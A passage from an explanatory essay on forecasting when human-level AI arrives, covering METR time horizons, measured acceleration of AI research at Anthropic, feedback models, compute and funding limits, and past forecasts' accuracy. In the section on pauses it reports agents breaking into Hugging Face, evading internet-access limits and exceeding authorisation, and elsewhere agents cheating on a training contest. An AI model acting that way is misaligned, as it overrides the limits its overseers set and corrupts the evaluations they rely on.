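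He compares these with the horizons we would expect from benchmarks. METR hasn't measured all the newest models, so he uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This gives roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure.

The table shows the formula's results for a 2,000-hour task, in years from autumn 2026, using these lower starting points. It also includes a slower doubling time for comparison.

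| Starting horizon, 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes (OpenAI) | 12.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| 9 minutes (Google) | 13.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 13.7 |

With a four-month doubling time, both starting points give dates in the first half of 2031. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which take 20 months at that rate. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon make up for gaps of this size. His stronger argument is that growth is slower in real work. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew "dramatically more slowly" between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that horizon doubled only once a year, it would not reach 2,000 hours until about 2039.

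Four months is a very short period to estimate a trend from, particularly at a single company. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because people tend to give a model harder work when it improves. Its success rate on 16-minute tasks can then stay the same even though it is more capable. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI could check for it by having an old model and a new one attempt the same sample of its researchers' requests.

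Part of the gap in levels could come from whose time is measured. Naam notes that an expert may finish a METR task as much as ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. If OpenAI's 16 minutes refers to its own researchers' time, the same work might take an outsider up to two hours and 40 minutes. That would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about three-fold.

But this doesn't justify the early dates in the first table. If an OpenAI researcher works ten times faster than an outsider, a year of her work would take the outsider ten years, so the target on METR's scale should be 20,000 hours instead of 2,000. If task length starts at the nine hours that benchmarks suggest and doubles every four months, it reaches that target in 3.7 years. That's close to the 4.3 years we get from OpenAI's data. The two approaches mostly agree once they use the same unit of time, and both give later dates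 than the usual calculation. They would diverge if Naam is right about the slower growth.

His comparison includes little from Anthropic, which hasn't published data of the same quality. But it is still the best check we have on whether METR's horizons apply to real work, and it suggests that 16 or 40 hours is too high a starting value for the formula.

### A model in which the doubling time changes

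The AI Futures Project's forecasting model also starts from METR's trend, but it ties longer horizons to more computing power and better research instead of assuming a constant doubling time. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more of the programming, so the next doubling arrives sooner. Horizons grow more slowly if companies can't add computing power or researchers fast enough. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model, according to METR (2026).

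The model also allows each doubling to be easier or harder than the last. Doublings might get easier because a person who can manage a one-year project can often manage a two-year one with few new skills. If agents learn to plan, keep notes and notice their own mistakes, they might eventually handle tasks of almost any length. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months. Forecasters who consider this plausible will give much earlier dates than the formula does, and METR's data on the longest tasks are too noisy to refute them.

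The group has added two other kinds of evidence that don't depend on METR's tasks. One is how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what matters for AI research, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since faster programming removes only one of the limits on research.

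The other is the revenue of AI companies. Customers pay for help with messy work as well as clean tasks, so revenue avoids the main weakness of METR's chart. But revenue can also grow because more people start using AI that hasn't improved. Marcus brought up his trillion-pound baby while discussing a forecast that Anthropic would earn $2 trillion in revenue in 2030.

All these additions leave a lot to the forecaster's judgement. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same model and the same METR data, but their median dates for AGI were still about four years apart.

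## What could bring the date much closer or push it much further away?

The formula for turning time horizons into dates works only if AI keeps improving at a predictable pace. Progress could speed up if AI does more of the research that improves AI. It could slow if current methods can't produce some ability that human-level agency requires, if companies run short of chips, power, money or data, or if people decide to hold it back.

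### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose researchers worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, including results for unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

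One of its main measurements uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

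METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, so if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast transcript, considers other explanations. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted so long.

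AI still contributes mostly by assisting human researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's view that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The public evidence for a faster pace is therefore better than the public evidence for what caused it.

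The result still surprised many people who follow the subject closely. In spring 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but "probably not enough to cause a large acceleration in progress" (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

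Anthropic has changed its assessment too. Its safety policy includes a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR replied in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had plausibly crossed it already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. This announcement was partly a forecast, because Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold.

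### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Companies improve their models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. If each supplied half of the old rate of progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If better methods supplied two-thirds of the old progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

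Finding better methods takes researchers' labour as well as computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, which gives a simple formula:

rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. She is unsure how much faster methods are improving, so she uses a range of two to three times, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work.

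Ten times is close to the 12-fold increase that Anthropic's employees reported. According to Infobae, METR treats their answers as very weak evidence, partly because people answered informal polls without much thought. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic also warns in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers' eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

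Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the square root. If labour were three times as important as experiments, tripling the rate would take only about four times as much labour, though that is still a lot. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed interpreting a fourfold gain strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post's author thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time, but would have radically shortened his timelines if he had believed it.

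### Why a little more feedback changes the date so much

Faster research produces better AI, which can speed up research again. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, notes that some economic models predict as much progress in a few months as many years would bring at the current rate. Whether this happens depends on how strong the feedback between AI and research is.

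Suppose human-level agency requires ten "old years" of progress, where an old year is as much progress as Anthropic would have made in a year at its old rate. The company now works twice as fast, so it finishes the first old year in six months. Each old year of progress then multiplies the pace by a feedback factor. If the factor is 1.1, the second old year takes about 5.5 months and the tenth takes 2.5 months, for a total of 3.4 years. If the factor is 0.9, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI improves, the tenth old year takes more than 15 months and the total is 8.4 years.

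The table shows how many calendar years this takes for the three paces that METR mentions:

| Pace today, compared with the old rate | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1 | Factor 1.1 | Factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 12.9 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 times | 8.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The distance of ten years of progress at the old rate is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. If today's pace is twice the old rate, the event happens within ten years in every column, but within three years only with a factor of 1.2. Feedback therefore most affects forecasts for the next few years.

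The feedback factor also changes how much the definition of human-level agency matters. If the pace starts at twice the old rate, moving the target from ten to 20 years' worth of progress at the old rate delays the date by 24 years with a factor of 0.9, five years with a factor of 1, and only about five months with a factor of 1.2. This may be why people who expect strong feedback often spend little time on definitions.

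Nobody has measured the factor. Better AI can take over more of the research, which raises the factor. But Cotra points out that the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate while new ideas are getting harder to find, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace at twice the old rate. She also says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In the example above, reaching the target in one year would take a factor of about 2, meaning the pace doubles with every year's worth of progress at the old rate. METR's public evidence doesn't show anything that strong.

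### What could limit the feedback?

The feedback weakens if some of the work can't go any faster. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in developing a model instantaneous, but the other 20% takes as long as before. The whole job then goes only five times as fast, however good the AI becomes. For example, a training run that needs a certain number of chips for three months will still take three months, unless researchers find a way to do without it.

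METR has tried to measure what AI can do without human help by comparing how much AI agents and people spend to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500. It then gave AI agents up to $10,000 per attempt to improve the record.

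An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of spending up to which it is a better buy than a person. METR's estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, while people have put about $250,000 worth of effort into the contest so far. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up the training by only about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but described most of them as parameter tweaking. Some agents also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

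This is good evidence that those agents couldn't do the research alone, but it doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and they have newer models than those in the contest. METR expects a person who uses AI well to do better than a person or an AI working alone, though in some of its earlier studies people did worse with AI than without it.

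AI seems to help most when somebody has already decided what to improve and a computer can measure the result. Tom's Hardware reports on an Anthropic test in which models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A page of notes titled *METR* describes a less clear-cut test, in which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview was poor at judging ideas, didn't test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions. If those weaknesses persist, people will have to keep choosing the research, and how fast they can do that will limit the feedback.

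METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in methods, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. A year is also short compared with most timelines, so the finding supports fast progress in 2027 but is little help in predicting 2030.

### Do current methods lack something essential?

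Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, the feedback may only produce better language models faster.

One of his arguments is that a language model's errors accumulate. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Even if *e* is only 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer is 37% for a thousand tokens and less than 0.01% for ten thousand.

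Recent results are strong evidence against this argument in its simple form. Agents now finish software tasks that take people many hours, and they may write far more than ten thousand tokens in doing so. They can do this because they run tests, notice mistakes and fix them, so an early error need not ruin the result. But errors still matter, since an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

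LeCun's other main argument is that a machine can't learn how the world works from text. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, because the teenager already understands how objects move and what other people are likely to do. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions from video and other sensory data, then use those predictions to plan.

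Researchers who disagree think companies can fill the remaining gaps with methods they already have. Training on a wider range of tasks could teach a model to plan and explore. Software around the model could store notes about its past work and retrieve them when needed. An agent might then do what a person with a good memory does, even though the model itself doesn't change after training.

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of these claims. The benchmark puts AI in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the goal by trial and error. LeCun's argument suggests this should be difficult for a language model. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and that its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard software. Astra scored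 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what information is available to the model.

If those features explain most of the difference between Astra's two scores, better software can make up for some weaknesses in memory without a new type of model. The results are also strong evidence that language models can learn at least something in an unfamiliar environment. But the environments are games, and an attempt is short compared with a year in a job. An employee gradually learns which colleagues to trust and which plans tend to fail, and may find it hard to write all of this down. None of these results shows that notes can replace that kind of learning.

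The evidence on reliability is mixed. Agents complete much longer tasks than they used to, but they still fail or cheat in ways a careful employee wouldn't. LeCun's position looks strongest on the physical world, since the results above are all from software. A forecast for HLMI, which includes physical tasks, should therefore allow more time for missing abilities than a forecast for an automated coder.

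These disagreements affect estimates for the next three years more than estimates for the next ten. Suppose human-level agency requires one breakthrough, and research at the old pace has a 10% chance of producing it each year. The table compares this with a case that requires two independent breakthroughs, pursued at the same time. If the pace doubles, each calendar year brings as much research progress as two years did before.

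| What is missing | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough, old pace | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| One breakthrough, pace doubled | 47% | 65% | 88% |
| Two breakthroughs, old pace | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Two breakthroughs, pace doubled | 22% | 42% | 77% |

Someone who thinks nothing is missing would replace all of these with the chance that companies can finish the remaining engineering. The rows with a doubled pace also assume that AI helps with breakthroughs as much as with well-specified tasks. METR's study doesn't show this, and Mythos Preview's poor judgement about ideas is a reason to doubt it.

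### When would chips, power, money or data run short?

For about a decade, companies have roughly quadrupled the computing power they use to train their largest models each year, but they can't do this forever. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reports that Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that progress depends on better hardware, better software and enough training data, and that shortages could slow it.

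In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that fourfold growth could probably continue until 2030, when the largest training run would use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. It expected electricity to be the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of chips. The estimate is two years old, but METR's more recent finding of no clear shortage within twelve months is consistent with it. A war in Taiwan or a blockade of the island could still cause a sudden shortage, because factories there make most of the world's advanced chips.

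Funding could also run short at about the same time. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. If this grew by 70% a year, it would reach about $5.7 trillion in 2030, or nearly 5% of what the world now produces in a year. Investors might provide that much if AI earned enough, but probably not on the basis of a forecast. Todd noted in the spring that revenue from the leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but thought Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

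Human-written text may run out first. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that companies would use up the supply of public human text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, but the shortage matters less than it would have a few years ago because models now produce much of their own data through reinforcement learning. However, examples of good judgement over a year-long project are scarce, and collecting more takes years.

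A shortage of computing power would slow progress without stopping it. If computing power and better methods each account for half of progress, and computing power doubles each year instead of quadrupling, its contribution halves and progress slows by a quarter. The full effect would be larger because researchers would also have less computing power for experiments. But better methods can make each chip more useful. Todd suggests this should raise the price of computing power, and in the spring he saw signs that prices might be rising.

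These limits will probably have little effect over the next three years unless something like a war interrupts supplies. Growth in spending and electricity will probably slow within five years, and almost certainly will within ten unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. This expected slowdown is a good reason to give the years before about 2031 a higher annual chance than the years after. Forecasters who accept this reasoning tend to think, like Lena in the earlier example, that current methods will either succeed soon or stall.

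### How much could decisions delay the date?

Companies have already paused some of their work. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

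A two-week pause barely changes a timeline measured in years. Shelving a release may not change when a capability is reached at all, because the model already exists and the company may be able to use it for its own research. Shelving does delay wide deployment, which some forecasters predict instead.

A longer pause at one company could also have only a small effect. If the leader stops for a year while a rival three months behind continues as before, the first system to reach the milestone arrives only three months late. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said in June that a halt by one company would change who leads without achieving anything wider. Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

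In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The Indian Express says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. METR was studying Anthropic at the time and found in October that the company was still moving about twice as fast as before. Companies' public support for slowing down is therefore weak evidence that they will do so.

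Amodei has since published a second essay, which proposes at least five elements for AI legislation as a minimum, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race. A law could bind every company in one country, but companies elsewhere could continue unless their governments agreed to similar rules.

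Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress does not require the company to stop developing AI. According to 80,000 Hours, by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. These precautions could take staff and computing power away from research, but nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

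Over three years, decisions are most likely to delay the date by weeks or months, because strict rules take time to write and enforce. Over five years, an agreement among the leading companies or a national law could delay it by a year or more. Over ten years, governments could negotiate a treaty that limits large training runs, and the delay could last as long as the treaty holds. The history of arms control shows that such agreements are possible, but we can't tell from it how likely one is for AI.

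### Why an unhindered forecast is different

Some timelines, like the AI Futures Project's, are conditional on nobody slowing AI down. Multiplying such a forecast by the chance that the condition holds can give the wrong answer, because people are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing quickly.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one. If nobody interferes, human-level agency has a 90% chance of arriving by 2031 on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow path, so her forecast without interference is 50%. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that governments impose a slowdown, which would push the date past 2031.

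Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI is on a fast path, which would reach human level by a given date, and a 30% chance that governments slow progress enough to miss that date. If a slowdown is equally likely on the fast and slow paths, her overall forecast is 50% × 70%, or 35%. But governments are more likely to act on the fast path, because rapid progress is more alarming. If the chance of a slowdown is 55% on the fast path and 5% on the slow path, the average is still 30%, but her overall forecast falls to 50% × 45%, or 22.5%.

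Governments that see rapid progress might instead spend more on AI because they fear falling behind a rival. So an interviewer who hears an early date should ask how the expert thinks governments would react if that date began to look correct.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can itself cause some of these reactions. A credible early date might persuade legislators to regulate AI, which would delay human-level agency, or persuade investors to pay for more data centres, which would bring it closer. In May 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, but nobody has shown that the forecast changed the date in either direction.

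McCandlish gave a more specific example after METR published its study. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives Anthropic's acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Publishing evidence that would make a forecast more accurate could therefore also bring the date closer. His explanation is plausible, but he also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

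A public prediction can still be correct if the forecaster knows how people will respond to it, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in "The Predictability of Social Events" (1954). Suppose the chance of human-level agency by 2031 would be 60% without a published forecast, and that governments respond to a published probability *p* by reducing the chance to 0.6 − 0.4*p*. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the chance falls to 36%. If she publishes 43%, it falls to 43%, so her forecast is correct.

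If publishing a forecast mainly attracts investment, the forecaster should adjust it upward instead. Suppose the true chance is 30% before she publishes and becomes 0.3 + 0.4*p* after she publishes a forecast of *p*. She should then publish 50%, because publishing that number makes the true chance 50%.

Nobody knows these formulas for AI. The reaction to a forecast depends on who publishes it, who believes it and what else is in the news that week. The reaction to one more survey of researchers would probably matter little, but it could matter a great deal if the head of a leading AI company told a government that human-level agents were a year away.

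## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an American economist who helped found AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and, if a generation is 30 years, Minsky's passed in 1997.

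Simon had some grounds for confidence. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had written a program that proved dozens of theorems in logic. Simon and Newell later predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Both took about forty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s.

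The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested that ten scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the proposal as one of five case studies and concludes that experts were generally overconfident.

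These cases don't show that AI researchers are always too optimistic, because until a machine can do any work a human can, only forecasts that gave too early a date can be proven wrong. Someone who said "2100" in 1965 may have been decades too late, but nobody can know yet. Few people remember the forecasts that were right, such as "not by 1985".

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% chance.

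Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular beliefs. One is that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. The other belief is that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough to protect their careers. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, which Armstrong and Sotala called weak evidence for the belief.

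Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers, since 13 of the other 33 predictions fell in the same range. But this finding rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public dataset has no column for whether somebody is an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. In that column, "expert authority" covers both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks therefore appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made an error.

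Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

So the cluster comes mostly from futurists and people trying to build AGI. We would expect this if people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it and publish a date. Armstrong warns that the data are extremely sparse, and AI Impacts considers about 30 of the 95 entries dubious for reasons unrelated to the mistaken column.

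Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the rest. They inferred that newer predictions probably suffer from the same biases. They may be right, but many of the newer predictions haven't had time to fail. For example, a prediction made in 2010 for 16 to 25 years ahead is for 2026 to 2035. Predicting the same interval for decades isn't necessarily a mistake if the forecaster reasons like Priya in the earlier example.

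### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of narrower milestones can be checked sooner. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers to forecast 32 such milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts after ChatGPT's release and judged them "just right" overall, though some were too late and others too early. The median respondent had expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026, and it did so in 2022. But machines still hadn't mastered folding laundry or the video game *Angry Birds*, which respondents had expected by then.

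Since then, most of the errors have been underestimates of AI progress. In October 2026 Todd compared various forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and their errors were small. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

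Three of his cases show what kind of evidence this is:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | How certain is the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Fairly certain, but the problems changed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | About 3.1 hours in spring 2026 | METR's own estimate, but the year isn't over |
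| AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem | Researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 | Provisional |

FrontierMath is the clearest case, since AI came close to Todd's 2030 forecast more than three years early. But in June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of the problems. A model can't get full marks when the answer key is wrong, so the correction may explain some of the rise between the two scores.

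The time-horizon case may be weaker evidence of how well people predict progress. If Todd means the spring panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, many of its members probably answered before METR published its figure for Claude Mythos Preview, so they hadn't seen the result for a model that already existed. Todd predicted 6 hours, which he says seems on track, but nobody can score his forecast until METR has tested the models available at the end of the year.

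The mathematics case would be the largest error by far if the result holds. OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd notes that confirmation could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, won't consider a solution until two years after publication, and then only if mathematicians have generally accepted it. Todd had himself given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

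Aidan McLau, an optimist, also missed on this question. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* records that he gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and marks the forecast as false. If OpenAI's proof is correct, he was about nine months too early (and wrong about the model), while the median researcher was 28 years too late. Scoring forecasts only as true or false would make McLau look worse than the median researcher.

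Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so it is more like a later rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%.

Todd chose which questions to include and scored his own forecasts, so we should treat his overall verdict with some caution. He counts three of his formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow, although some of them can't be settled until the end of 2026 or later. He thinks one, a median of $225 billion for the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, may even be too high. His misses over the 18 months are also closer to one surprise than to several. If AI progress in general was faster than people expected,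 they would be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once.

### Were other forecasters also too slow?

A tournament with questions fixed in advance avoids the problem of choosing them afterwards. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The organisers describe the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They looked at the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

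| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, as Todd also found. They don't seem to underestimate technology in general, since they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

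People who followed AI more closely did much better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter about AI and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than most researchers did. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a set of open-ended machine-learning problems.

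Their other forecasts were less accurate. They expected AI to solve 62% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark, and it solved 82%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, they forecast 88%, and the result was about 81%. Their least accurate forecast was for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

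Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore too strong, at least for benchmarks in 2025. In August 2025, he forecast a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than this group had forecast for the end of 2025. But even this unusually bullish group underestimated revenue by nearly half, so it is hard to argue that they were just caught up in hype.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Underestimating progress on benchmarks is the most common error in these studies. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the economic effects.

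### How fast has reality moved compared with *AI 2027*?

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated numbers, which makes it easier to check than most predictions about AI. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its numbers for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. A grade of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

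In the scenario, the leading AI company's value reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and didn't reach $500 billion until October, six months later. On a simple count of months, this part of the scenario happened at about a third of the predicted speed.

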